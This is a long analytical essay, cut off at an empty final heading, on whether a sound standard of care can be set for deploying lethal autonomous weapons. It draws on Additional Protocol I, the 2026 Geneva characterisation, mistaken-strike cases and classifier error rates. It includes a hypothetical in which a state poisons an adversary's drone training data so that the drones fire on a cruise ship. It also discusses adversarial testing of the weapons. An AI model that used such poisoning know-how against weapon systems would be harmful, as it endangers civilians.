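# Can a Sound Standard of Care Be Formulated for Deploying Lethal Autonomous Weapons?

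## What is a standard of care, and which weapons are in question?

A standard of care is the minimum effort someone must make to avoid wrongful harm; anyone who does less is at fault. Courts apply such standards to drivers, surgeons and shipowners. Armed forces face a comparable expectation when they choose targets and weapons. Lawyers, philosophers and governments disagree over how it could extend to autonomous weapons, which, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) traces the debate to the early 2000s. The debate became much more active in 2012, when the United States Department of Defense issued a policy on such weapons and the campaign group Human Rights Watch published a report opposing them.

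The person who releases an autonomous weapon does not know exactly which object it will strike. Newer kinds use recognition software trained on data, and even their builders cannot list in advance everything it will treat as a target. Given this uncertainty, how much effort to spare civilians is enough?

### Duty, standard and fault

A duty of care is an obligation to take care toward someone else, as a driver has toward pedestrians, and a standard of care sets how much care that obligation requires, such as watching the road, keeping to the speed limit and having the brakes checked. Legal drafters often combine the two. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the liability of AI developers, cites a since-abandoned European Union proposal that defined a duty of care as "a required standard of conduct" for avoiding damage to life, property and other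 legal interests. The distinction matters for weapons because the duty is hardly in dispute, while governments and scholars argue about what it requires. Even Russia, which opposes new restrictions, accepts that the law of war applies in full to weapons that use AI, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Falling short of a standard of care is one of several kinds of fault. Suppose a van hits a child outside a school. A driver who steered at the child acted with intent. A driver who knew that children cross there at that hour, saw the danger and sped through anyway was reckless, which means consciously disregarding a serious risk. A driver who never noticed the school sign, though any reasonable driver would have, was negligent. Negligence requires no guilty state of mind, only conduct below the standard of care. Strict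 liability requires no fault at all. In Germany, for example, a vehicle's keeper must generally compensate a pedestrian whom the vehicle injures, however well the driver drove.

A standard of care determines whether conduct is negligent. More serious kinds of fault, such as intent and recklessness, depend on the person's state of mind, while strict liability applies however carefully the person acted. Requiring states to pay for every civilian their autonomous weapons kill would be a form of strict liability. That may be a good idea, but a commander could not use it as a standard for deciding whether to launch.

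Care also has to be judged by what people knew beforehand. Imagine two drivers who pass the school at the same low speed, and a child who runs out from behind a parked bus in front of one of them. Both drove identically, so if one took due care (conduct that meets the standard), the other did too. Similarly, a driver who races past and hits nobody is lucky but still at fault. The usual legal test, called objective reasonableness, is whether a reasonable actor with the same information would have acted in the same way. Ignorance excuses only those who could not reasonably have found out, so a driver who skipped the brake inspection is not excused when the brakes fail. This matters greatly for weapons because much of what a commander knows about a munition depends on earlier testing.

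American courts often look to common practice to decide what care is reasonable, but common practice does not settle the matter. Kierans and colleagues recall a 1932 case in which a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached its duty of care, although tugs commonly sailed without one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost for lack of one. In a 1947 case the American judge Learned Hand turned that reasoning into a formula. An actor is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Nobody computes this while driving, and many people will object to pricing lives. But the formula does show that weighing a precaution requires some estimate of P, which here is the chance that the weapon hits the wrong thing.

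### From ship guns to trained cameras

Weapons that find their own targets were in use before the debate about them began. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships against missiles and aircraft, entered service with the United States Navy in 1980. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) reports that the gun searches for targets, tracks them, fires and checks whether it has destroyed them, with no operator input during the engagement, and that more than twenty other states have adopted it. Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it detects a target and then dives into it. Harpy homes in on the emissions of enemy radars.

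These machines identify targets by narrow signatures, such as a fast object closing on a warship. Such an object is seldom civilian, and Sari notes that armed forces have so far used automated systems of this sort mainly where there are few civilians. Cameras with image recognition can detect a wider range of targets, including vehicles that emit no signal and share roads with farmers and aid convoys.

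Sari distinguishes weapons from decision-support software such as Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that detects and classifies objects in drone video and satellite images. Maven's output goes to human analysts, so a person makes at least one decision between that output and any use of force, a step that an autonomous weapon lacks.

The recognition software in a camera-guided weapon is typically a learned system, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by hand. Developers collect many thousands of images, and people label each one as, for example, an armoured vehicle, truck, bus or empty road. The software is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that uses millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an image's pixel values into a score for each label. The scores are useless at first. After each batch of images, the training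 program measures how far the scores were from the human labels, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. After enough rounds, the scores agree with the labels on most of the training images. Developers then test the network on images they held back, to see whether it also labels those correctly.

In use, the weights normally stay fixed. The camera supplies a frame and the network returns scores, for example 0.91 for armoured vehicle and 0.06 for truck. Ordinary code then compares the top score with a threshold. With these scores, the munition attacks if the threshold is 0.90 but flies on if it is 0.95. A higher threshold usually means fewer false engagements (strikes on people or objects that the weapon should not have attacked) but more missed targets, so whoever sets it is making a decision about care. The score of 0.91 can be read as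 a 91% chance that the object is an armoured vehicle only if the developers have checked the scores against objects and conditions like the ones in front of the camera.

### What states agreed in Geneva

For years governments could not agree on what counted as a lethal autonomous weapon. Taddeo and Blanchard compared twelve official definitions. France described lethal autonomous weapons as future systems that did not yet exist. The United Kingdom reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that understand "higher-level intent and direction", which no weapon did. Under the British definition, a government could renounce autonomous weapons without giving up anything it planned to build. Norway excluded highly automatic weapons already in service under tight limits of place and time. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), by contrast, counted any weapon that can select and attack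 targets without human intervention, including the Phalanx.

On 4 September 2026, a group of experts from the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible instrument. Paragraph 25 of this 2026 Geneva text gives a common characterisation of these weapons. A lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and other technical parts "operating together". It must be "capable" of finding a target, choosing it and attacking it with fatal results, all without a human operator stepping in. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes and criticises this characterisation.

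ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the draft as "workable and principled", but the text is not binding. The treaty's review conference in November ended with an agreement to hold more talks but no firm commitment, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 member states will continue talks until 2028. These states still disagree about what their own wording means.

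One difficulty is deciding which components count as part of the weapon, which anyone who has to test or approve it would need to know. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. That phrase would exclude a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The Chair held that "operating together" conveys the same meaning. EJIL: Talk! questions whether it does, because in a network of sensors and launchers, the node that identifies a target and the node that fires can change with circumstances, so it may not be possible to say in advance which assets make up the weapon.

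The word "capable" broadens the characterisation further. In the United Nations transcript of a session held shortly before adoption, the Chair stated for the record that only what a system can do matters, not its design purpose or primary function. On that reading, the characterisation seems to cover the Phalanx, since it can shoot down a crewed aircraft.

States also disagreed about whether the characterisation should mention lethality. Greece called lethality crucial, while Denmark objected that the law of war contains no such criterion and Belgium feared that the word would exclude less-than-lethal weapons. They compromised on a sub-paragraph that, in the 2025 draft, kept a system within the characterisation even if its user employs it only to injure people or damage objects.

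The dispute most relevant to a standard of care concerns the exclusion of systems from the characterisation when the personnel behind the attack have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Norway's delegate said that a particular convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group, whereas "enemy vehicles" is not. The Chair's recorded understanding is similar. The exclusion applies if people pick out a formation, but the system is covered if they name only a class and it determines which members to strike.

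Ireland called the exclusion a loophole. Its delegate argued, in the United Nations transcript of 31 August, that the operator's assessment of the target becomes more out of date the longer and further a weapon flies. Brazil wanted the exclusion to depend also on the moment and circumstances of the attack. Israel replied that what matters is who determines the target. China replied that fixing the moment would bring in weapons set off by their victims, which armies have used since the First World War. Perhaps most usefully, Singapore's delegate said that a state can determine only the expected circumstances of an engagement, never the exact ones.

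Ireland has a strong point about care. A munition launched at a chosen convoy may still need its camera to distinguish that convoy from other traffic when it arrives half an hour later. Placing the mission outside paragraph 25 does not reduce the risk of hitting the wrong vehicle. The characterisation is a fair guide to which weapons states have in mind, but the demand for care should extend beyond it.

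### A munition over a road

In a hypothetical case, a commander learns that enemy armour is moving through farmland and releases a loitering munition to find and strike armoured vehicles. It can search a square area five kilometres on a side for up to an hour. The munition carries a camera and a learned classifier, and nobody approves the individual strike. Civilian trucks use a road that crosses the area.

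On the Chair's reading, this mission falls clearly within the characterisation, because the commander has named a class of target but no particular vehicle. The mission also fits what Sari describes as the widespread working assumption that autonomous weapons match sensor data against a target profile set by people, rather than defining their own target sets. The commander thus selects the class, "armoured vehicles", and the munition selects the particular vehicle at a particular time and place.

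The case is easy in one respect, because a tank stays a military object. The ICRC distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, from those that become targets through use, such as a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A camera cannot detect that history from the bus's appearance. With tanks, the main danger in the box is that the weapon mistakes something else, such as a truck, for armour. If nobody can state a sound standard for this case, a sound standard for objects that become targets through use is unlikely.

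Suppose the munition destroys a grain truck. Whether anyone was at fault depends on what the commander knew about traffic on the road, what the developers' trials had covered, who approved the weapon for farmland in that season, and what a reasonable person in each position would have asked for beforehand.

### What would make a standard sound

A standard for this case should meet four conditions. First, it must be clear enough to guide action. A commander who sees trucks on the road has to be able to work out whether a launch is allowed, and cannot do so from the instruction "take reasonable care" alone.

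The standard must also be strict enough to protect civilians. If every army released such munitions after the same limited trials, the practice would be common but, as in the tugboat case, might still be careless. A standard that a commander could meet just by sincerely trusting the weapon would also be too lax.

Third, people must be able to meet the standard. "Never hit a truck" is clear and protective, but neither an autonomous weapon nor a human gun crew could guarantee it. A rule that no use of the weapon can satisfy is in effect a ban. A ban may be the right answer, but its supporters should defend it as a ban.

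Finally, someone other than the commander must be able to check, from test results and records, whether the people responsible made the required effort, preferably before a launch as well as after a death. This condition can conflict with the first. A limit of one false engagement in ten thousand would be clear, but it would be of little use if nobody could gather the evidence to show that a weapon meets it.

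## What care does the law of war already require?

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, has no single standard of care, so an attacker has to assemble one from several articles of Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Some of these articles require a result, and a state that fails to produce it is in breach however hard it tried. Under others, a state complies by making the required effort, even if civilians die. If the munition over the farm road destroys a grain truck, whether the state broke the law may depend on which kind of duty applies. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but most of the treaty's targeting rules also bind states as customary law.

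### Reviewing the weapon

Article 36 applies first, often years before any attack. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether its use "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law. Lawyers call this a weapons review. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2023 study by Bruun, Bo and Goussac for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that the article binds only parties to the Protocol, though many states regard such reviews as good practice.

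Article 36 demands a result in one respect, because a state that fields the munition without determining whether its use would be lawful has broken the rule, even if the munition never hits a civilian. But the article does not specify how sure the reviewers must be. States would probably accept a test of good faith and objective reasonableness, applied to the trial results. Neil Davison, who has advised the ICRC, argued in 2018 for a stricter test. He reasoned that reviewers need very high confidence that an autonomous weapon will work predictably and reliably, because its user judges the lawfulness of an attack earlier than the user of an ordinary weapon does.

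The words "some or all" allow a review to approve a weapon with conditions. *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sanders and Copeland, 2020) says that reviews should restrict a weapon's use wherever it cannot predictably and reliably comply with the law. Reviewers might approve the munition for use against armour in open country by day but refuse to approve it for towns. These limits define its operating envelope, meaning the places, conditions, targets and durations for which a state has tested and approved it.

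Such approvals go out of date when weapons use learned systems. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a symposium exercise in which an enemy put tyres on its tanks and the sensors stopped recognising them. An army would want to update the software within hours, but a classifier retrained to recognise tanks covered in tyres may also mistake farm machinery for tanks. Article 36 contains no test for when a modified weapon becomes a new one that needs another review.

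### Aim and proportion

Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Trying to spare civilians does not excuse such an attack. But the article forbids ways of attacking, so it does not guarantee that civilians will be unharmed. An attack does not become indiscriminate because the wind carries a carefully aimed shell into a barn, but firing blindly is indiscriminate even if the shells hit only soldiers.

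Legal experts disagree about whether a commander can direct the munition at a "specific" objective without knowing which tank it will find. SIPRI put questions of this sort to 27 experts in Stockholm in November 2022. Bruun and colleagues report that lawyers have traditionally taken a specific objective to mean one person or object that the attacker has identified. Some participants thought the term could also cover a class of objectives, in which case the munition would meet the requirement. Others pointed to Article 51(5)(a), which prohibits bombardment that treats clearly separate objectives in a town, village or similar concentration of civilians as a single one. That argument looks weak for open farmland, but would be much stronger if the search area included a village.

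The experts did agree that the law prohibits weapons that are "predictably unpredictable", such as one that attacks everything that moves. They disagreed about weapons that keep learning after release. A handful considered these indiscriminate by nature because users could no longer assess them, while a few replied that such learning might improve reliability if it was tested and reviewed first. The munition's weights are fixed, so that dispute doesn't apply to it. It also fits the position of the United States, which accepts uncertainty about when and where force will fall as long as the weapon strikes only within its programmed target profile and a set area. But if the munition classifies a grain truck as armour and strikes it, it has struck outside that profile even though its software registered a match.

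The rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule therefore concerns the attacker's expectations of both harm and advantage, not the eventual death toll. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, counts victims of mistaken identification among the incidental casualties that an attacker must weigh.

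If that is right, the commander needs to know the munition's error rate. Suppose that forty civilian trucks pass beneath the munition before it finds any armour, and that its classifier mistakes one truck in a thousand for a tank. If the errors are independent, the chance that it strikes a truck is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4%. At one error in a hundred, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Most people would see these as very different attacks, but the commander can't tell them apart from the launch point without knowing the error rate.

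### Verifying, choosing and calling off

Article 57, on precautions in attack, contains most of what the Protocol says about care. It begins with a duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. This is a duty of effort. Quéguiner argues that it has legal force of its own, because "military operations" include troop movements and other activity before combat. It is less clear whether the duty also covers weapon design. Some SIPRI participants believed that states must build weapons whose users can still call off an attack. Others regarded a fail-safe as just another feature for a commander to consider when choosing a weapon.

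People who plan or decide upon an attack must also "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. Quéguiner says explicitly that this is not an obligation of result, but the attacker must still use the most effective means reasonably available, look for more information in case of doubt, and hold fire when there is only suspicion. Quéguiner criticises American strikes in Iraq in 2003 that reportedly hit buildings believed to contain senior Iraqi figures, without firm knowledge of who was there. If time passes between the decision and the strike, the attacker must check that nothing has changed.

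The word "feasible" limits the duty, and states argued over its meaning when negotiating the Protocol. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024) recounts that Britain and others took it to mean everything practicable in the circumstances, including circumstances relevant to military success. The ICRC, in its commentary, found this reading too broad because military success could then take precedence over civilians.

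The commander with the munition can verify much, such as whether armour is in the area, how many trucks use the road and at what hours, but not the particular vehicle that the munition will attack, because nobody has selected it at launch. The classifier makes that final check. When there is doubt, the Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is not in military use. Programmers can approximate doubt with a score threshold, and could make the munition circle for another look at anything that scores between 0.90 and 0.95, though the same network may make the same mistake twice. Most of the SIPRI participants, perhaps all, thought that coded doubt could serve as an extra safeguard but should not replace human evaluation.

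Attackers must also take all feasible precautions in choosing "means and methods of attack" to avoid or minimise civilian harm. Quéguiner gives some examples. In the 1991 Gulf War, pilots were advised to attack urban bridges lengthwise, so that bombs that fell short or long would land in the river and not on houses. In Iraq in 2003, American forces tried to bomb urban areas at night, when the streets were empty. The equivalent for the munition would be launching when farm traffic is light or excluding the road from the search area.

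Lawyers disagree more about whether the commander may use the munition at all if a better weapon is available. Several deny that the law ever requires the most precise weapon. Quéguiner partly disagrees, arguing that states need not buy precision weapons but must use the ones they have where practically possible. West applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that a state must use an autonomous weapon where feasible if it identifies targets better than the available people do, and that the law prohibits its use if it does worse. This is the closest these rules come to a performance threshold, but the threshold is relative, so an army with poor alternatives could use a less accurate weapon.

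Article 57(2)(b) is the hardest part to reconcile with an unsupervised munition. An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. On 14 April 1999, NATO planners began to doubt that the convoys they were bombing in Yugoslavia were military, since the Yugoslav army did not usually travel in such large columns. They suspended the attacks for more than twenty minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. When it reported a mixture of military and civilian vehicles, NATO called off the attacks. Quéguiner, who recounts this, adds that the doubts should have arisen before the first wave of strikes. In another case that month, a pilot who had launched a weapon at a radar noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into some woods.

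In both cases a person saw something unexpected and understood what it meant. Nobody is watching the munition's camera feed, so nothing can become apparent to anyone. Bruun and colleagues report that several states therefore read the rule as requiring real-time human involvement. Germany has argued that humans need not exercise physical control at all times if they have "sufficient assurance" beforehand that the weapon will act foreseeably and lawfully. It has also argued that a weapon may lawfully deactivate itself. The German reading would allow the munition, but much would depend on what counts as sufficient assurance.

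### The reasonable commander and the reasonable mistake

Tribunals and military manuals judge targeting decisions by objective reasonableness, asking what a reasonable commander would have decided. This test leads to the idea of the honest and reasonable mistake. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic suggests that a state does not violate the law of war if its forces sincerely believed that a target was military and had reasonable grounds for the belief. Schmitt and Schauss add that the law permits more uncertainty in targeting when the target is more valuable.

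The best-known dispute over such a mistake concerns Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled airliner. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the warship USS Vincennes mistook it for a hostile aircraft over the Persian Gulf and fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board. According to RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021), the US Department of Defense concluded that the crew had made an honest and reasonable mistake and had not been negligent.

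Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice. The United States pleaded that its ships were in combat and that an unidentified aircraft was approaching rapidly and did not respond to repeated radio warnings. Iran's *Observations and Submissions* attributed the deaths partly to a hostile American policy in the Gulf. By then, Britain, Italy, France, Argentina, Japan, Germany and Brazil seemed to have accepted the American view that a state might not be legally responsible for acting on a mistaken belief that it was under attack. The United States offered to compensate the families, and the two countries settled in 1996 before the Court ruled.

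Even the findings of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that also investigated, are in dispute. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Legal Issues*, a study of the case, says that ICAO and the US Navy both found the mistake reasonable. RMLNLU Law Review says that ICAO condemned the use of force and did not address whether the mistake was honest or reasonable. The precedent is therefore weaker than it looks, because it shows that several governments were willing to accept the excuse, but no court has confirmed that it applied.

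A mistake can also breach the law without being a crime. In January 2020 Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran that they had mistaken for a threat. Just Security's *Iran Plane Downing Likely a Violation of International Humanitarian Law* (2020) concludes that the strike was probably unlawful but not a war crime. Armed forces tend to close a case by calling it a "mistake", but that label does not establish that anyone took reasonable care beforehand. Hathaway and Khan's *"Mistakes" in War* (2024) cites the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and which the Pentagon called a "tragic mistake".

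The Vincennes defence would apply poorly to the munition. Milanovic would allow mistaken self-defence only for on-the-spot reactions to an overwhelming threat that leaves no time to deliberate. The crew of a warship may be in that position, but a commander who sends a munition to search for an hour is not. The Vincennes crew also held a false belief about a particular aircraft, while the commander in the farmland had no belief about the grain truck, only a general belief that the munition would tell trucks from tanks. An investigator would have to judge whether that belief was reasonable from trial reports, rather than from what anyone saw that afternoon.

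Pacholska, in *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction*, argues that responsibility is hard to assign here because of older uncertainties in the law about mistakes, not because of AI. That seems largely correct. Lawyers could leave those uncertainties unresolved while mistakes happened one at a time, each in different circumstances. But a classifier copied into thousands of munitions repeats the same kind of mistake, at a rate that someone could have measured.

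### When a machine mistakenly starts the fighting

The rules so far apply once a war is under way. A separate body of law, *jus ad bellum*, governs whether a state may use force in the first place, and it does not specify a standard of care either. A strict reading of the United Nations Charter would make a state responsible for any mistaken act of self-defence, because the Charter permits self-defence only "if an armed attack occurs". The more accepted reading, in line with what governments said about the Vincennes, excuses a state that acted in good faith and was objectively reasonable.

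Legal scholars have written almost nothing about how this applies when a state delegates the decision to a machine. Three scenarios from the small literature illustrate the stakes. All involve armed underwater drones that patrol indefinitely and fire missiles when they detect an attack on their own country, State A.

In the scenario of the flawed system, State A has put its drones through its normal tests, including trials under realistic conditions. When two State B warships pass lawfully through A's territorial sea, the drones mistake this for an imminent attack and sink both. The cause could be poor training data, weak tests, an over-sensitive threshold or deployment in unsuitable waters, and A's engineers may never find out which. Under strict liability, A has plainly broken the law. Under objective reasonableness, it may not have, if it can show that it built and tested the drones with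 reasonable care. A should bear the burden of proof, and it might owe compensation in any case. A reasonable state would also withdraw the drones and retest them. The law of war adds little here because warships are military objectives. The remaining issue is whether A's weapons review was adequate.

In the case of the poisoned system, State B corrupts the data on which State A trains its drones. The drones mistake a cruise ship with a thousand passengers, registered in neighbouring State C, for a warship about to attack, and fire at the ship and at a naval operations centre on C's territory. If B corrupted the data before A's weapons review, A is probably responsible, since a reasonable state would have protected its data and its tests should have exposed the problem. If B hacked the drones after the review, A could argue that it had taken reasonable security measures. It could also plead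 *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond a state's control that makes compliance impossible, though this defence fails if A contributed to the event or accepted the risk of it. B may also be responsible, because although the law does not necessarily forbid sabotaging an enemy's weapons, B did nothing to stop the corrupted drones from killing civilians.

The competing systems end up in combat although neither is defective. A's drones meet State B's drones just outside A's waters and probe them with active sonar. B's drones jam the sonar, as their developers trained them to do. A's drones treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots. B's drones treat any shot in their direction as an attack, and sink A's drones. Each step is arguably defensible, though jamming is a poor reason to fire even a warning shot. In 2015 both states might have called the encounter unforeseeable. Now that many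 navies operate such drones, the better view is that both states were at fault for not testing their drones against other machines.

For states that deploy lethal autonomous weapons, objective reasonableness would require enough good-quality training data, thorough testing during development and in operational conditions, limits that keep any force necessary and proportionate, and a serious weapons review. A more demanding version would add three checks before deployment: a very high level of confidence in the system's performance, attempts by friendly hackers to break into it, and trials against an adversarial system run by the state itself or an ally. States may object that these checks go beyond what reasonableness requires, so one proposal would raise the standard to "abundance of caution", modeled on rules in other fields that restrict hazards before science has settled how dangerous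 they are.

The extra checks are sensible, and two of them suit the munition well. Its developers could hire people to try to fool the classifier with paint, nets and tyres, and could corrupt a copy of the training data to see whether their tests detect it. But the stricter standard, as applied to the flawed drones, comes close to inferring carelessness from the accident. The argument is that State A would probably fail the standard because rigorous testing and a high confidence level should have prevented the error. Even a weapon with a very low error rate will occasionally err, so unless somebody states beforehand what rate is acceptable, "abundance of caution" could turn into strict liability whenever something goes wrong.

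### Diligence, foresight and "appropriate care"

There are three other formulations of the care that people owe when they use autonomous weapons. Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders hold that the law requires due diligence in targeting decisions, and that this is also the minimum for a machine that performs the task on a person's behalf. Due diligence is a familiar legal idea, and applying it here avoids lowering the standard because software does the work. But diligence describes a person's effort, and a classifier makes none, so a court would have to examine either its error rate or the diligence of the people who trained, tested and released it.

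Bruun and colleagues approach the problem through knowledge. In their account, users must be able to reasonably foresee and limit the effects of the weapon. The Stockholm participants listed what a user should know:

- the kinds of people or objects that the weapon could strike in the area and time concerned
- what influences whether and when it strikes
- which features of the environment could affect how it functions
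- how and when the user can intervene
- the facts that bear on whether the attack is lawful
- the risk of error, malfunction and misidentification

Several participants thought it neither legally nor practically feasible to require deep technical knowledge of the programming. The list helps the commander in the farmland, who could get most of the information from a map, a manual and a briefing, but the final item can come only from tests run by someone else.

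States and experts also appeared to agree that an unintended strike is not a violation, provided that it resulted from an error nobody intended or foresaw and that the force took sufficient care. They did not agree on how much care is sufficient, or on whether to call it "sufficient", "due" or "reasonable". They also do not share definitions of "accident", "malfunction" and "technical error". A government could exploit this lack of agreement to avoid responsibility, as some participants feared.

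The phrase "appropriate care" comes from the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States drafted and that 54 states had endorsed by September 2024. It says states should ensure that personnel "exercise appropriate care in the development, deployment and use" of military AI. West, a Canadian scholar of national security law, points out that this is not a term from the law of war. A similar phrase appears in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. West reads it as requiring conscious decisions in context, informed by how the system functions, the user's training, the target and surroundings, and the law.

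In West's more detailed version, the commander would find out how many people or objects of doubtful status are in the area, how well the system distinguishes between them, how often its targeting data is updated, and whether it holds fire when in doubt. It would also help to know whether the system can spare some lawful targets, such as schools in military use. After an unlawful strike, an investigator would ask whether the commander reasonably understood the weapon, authorised it for its intended purpose and in line with the law, and responded properly if it went wrong. West recommends predictability, training and discipline for armed forces as institutions. Training should include practice in resisting automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer over other evidence.

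This is the most practical of the three formulations, and it improves on Article 57, which addresses those who "plan or decide upon an attack", by including developers. Yet West often describes the goal as a commander's confidence in the system, and says that the law prohibits deployment without it. A good demonstration can easily make a commander confident. The requirement that commanders reasonably understand the weapon keeps the standard from becoming a test of whether they sincerely trust it, but only if "reasonably" refers to evidence of a particular strength, which neither West nor the Declaration specifies.

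### How much confidence is enough?

The parties to this debate have not settled when an attack begins. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". The United States considers that merely activating a weapon system might not be an attack, while some of the Stockholm participants argued that every shot is an attack. If the munition's attack begins at launch, the commander can take the required precautions then, using the information available, but if it begins when the munition dives, the duty to verify arises when no person is involved.

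The larger gap is that the law of war sets no maximum failure rate for any weapon. A weapon's users do not need absolute certainty about its effects. Governments have proposed that they be "reasonably certain" or "sufficiently certain", but neither phrase specifies how certain that is. Boulanin notes in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (2015) that a test may show that a weapon recognises a lawful target 30, 80 or 100 percent of the time, and that reviewers have to decide case by case which rate to accept. A high recognition rate also does not rule out misidentification, since a munition could detect every tank in the area and still mistake trucks for tanks.

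There are decent reasons not to write a figure into law. A rate that is tolerable in an empty desert would be reckless beside a market, and the value of the target matters too. But without a legal figure, the commander has to decide whether the rate is acceptable. Suppose two commanders receive the same report of trials in which the munition attacked two trucks out of a thousand. Both read it, check the traffic and consult a lawyer. One then launches over the farm road and the other refuses. A court could have faulted either commander for skipping any of those precautions, but it has no agreed basis for deciding whether two in a thousand was too many.

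## Why are learned weapons hard to predict?

The error rate that the two commanders disagreed about, two trucks in a thousand, was measured in the munition's trials. On a different road in a different month, the classifier could do much worse, and nobody might notice before a strike.

With fixed weights, the software produces the same scores for the same image every time. Its behavior is still hard to predict because nobody knows exactly which images the camera will supply or can work out in advance what scores millions of weights will produce for all of them.

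### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

A weapon is unpredictable in the mildest sense when people know how often it errs but not when. Artillery crews are used to this, since they know how widely their shells scatter but not where the next one will land. Lee's *An Ethics Framework for Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes British doctrine from 2011 that expected the same of autonomous aircraft, whose overall activity would be predictable although "individual actions may not be". A munition that mistakes two trucks in a thousand for targets has about an 8% chance of striking one if it passes forty. A commander can weigh that chance against the value of the target.

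An average still doesn't show how errors are distributed. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six self-driving systems that have the same expected score, 62.5%, but different patterns of failure. If all the munition's errors happen at dusk, a commander can avoid them by launching at noon, but choosing the hour doesn't help if they are scattered through the day.

A weapon can also be unpredictable because nobody knows its error rate. Suppose the developers ran their trials in a dry summer and the commander launches in a wet autumn. The rate might still be two in a thousand, or it might have risen to fifty in a thousand, in which case the chance of hitting one of the forty trucks is about 87%. Learned Hand's formula requires a value for P, and a range from 8% to 87% could justify either launching or refusing. A careful commander might assume the worst case, but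 would need some idea of how high the error rate could be.

Finally, the weapon may make a kind of error that nobody has thought of. A combine harvester has a long pipe for unloading grain, and the classifier might respond to it as it does to a gun barrel. If the developers never thought of harvesters, no trial included one and nobody warned the commander about the harvest. A reasonable actor with the same information would not have checked for this error either, so the test of objective reasonableness gives little basis for finding anyone at fault. Yet Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* warns that data errors can leave people responsible for a machine that behaves in ways nobody anticipated.

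Self-driving cars suggest how common such surprises are. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, sorts crashes in California in 2023 into four kinds. Developers had anticipated two of them, missed obstacles and bad planning, which together accounted for 17% of the crashes. In the other 83%, cars braked for obstacles that did not exist or failed to cope with unexpected behaviour by other road users. These problems emerged only on public roads. The figures probably overstate how common surprises are, because developers work to prevent the problems they foresee, which leaves unforeseen problems with a larger share of the crashes. Even so, developers had not anticipated the two most common kinds of crash despite years of engineering.

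Holland Michel argues in *Known Unknowns* (2021) that all autonomous systems are liable to failures that are both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. This complicates assigning fault, because people can foresee that something will go wrong but not what it will be.

Holland Michel's earlier study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), distinguishes predictability, meaning that a system does what people expect, from understandability, meaning that it does so for reasons people can understand. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) summarises the finding that neither quality is static or universally measurable, because both depend partly on the user's knowledge and the surroundings. A munition may therefore be predictable to the engineers who trained it, on their own test range, but unpredictable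 to a commander using it somewhere else.

Predictability also differs from reliability, which is how often a system performs as intended. A munition that attacked every harvester would be unreliable but, once people knew about the fault, quite predictable. Correct outcomes can also be unpredictable, as Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*. The munition might ignore an advancing column and destroy a broken-down tank beside a farmhouse. It would have recognised its target correctly, but the commander would not have weighed the danger to the people in the house.

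Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, doubts that focusing on predictability will do much to reduce awful outcomes. Conroy argues that people meticulously planned some of the most shocking harms involving AI in current wars, and that the software worked exactly as they intended. This is a fair warning about priorities, but those harms were deliberate, and a standard of care is meant to address unintended ones.

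### Conditions the trials did not cover

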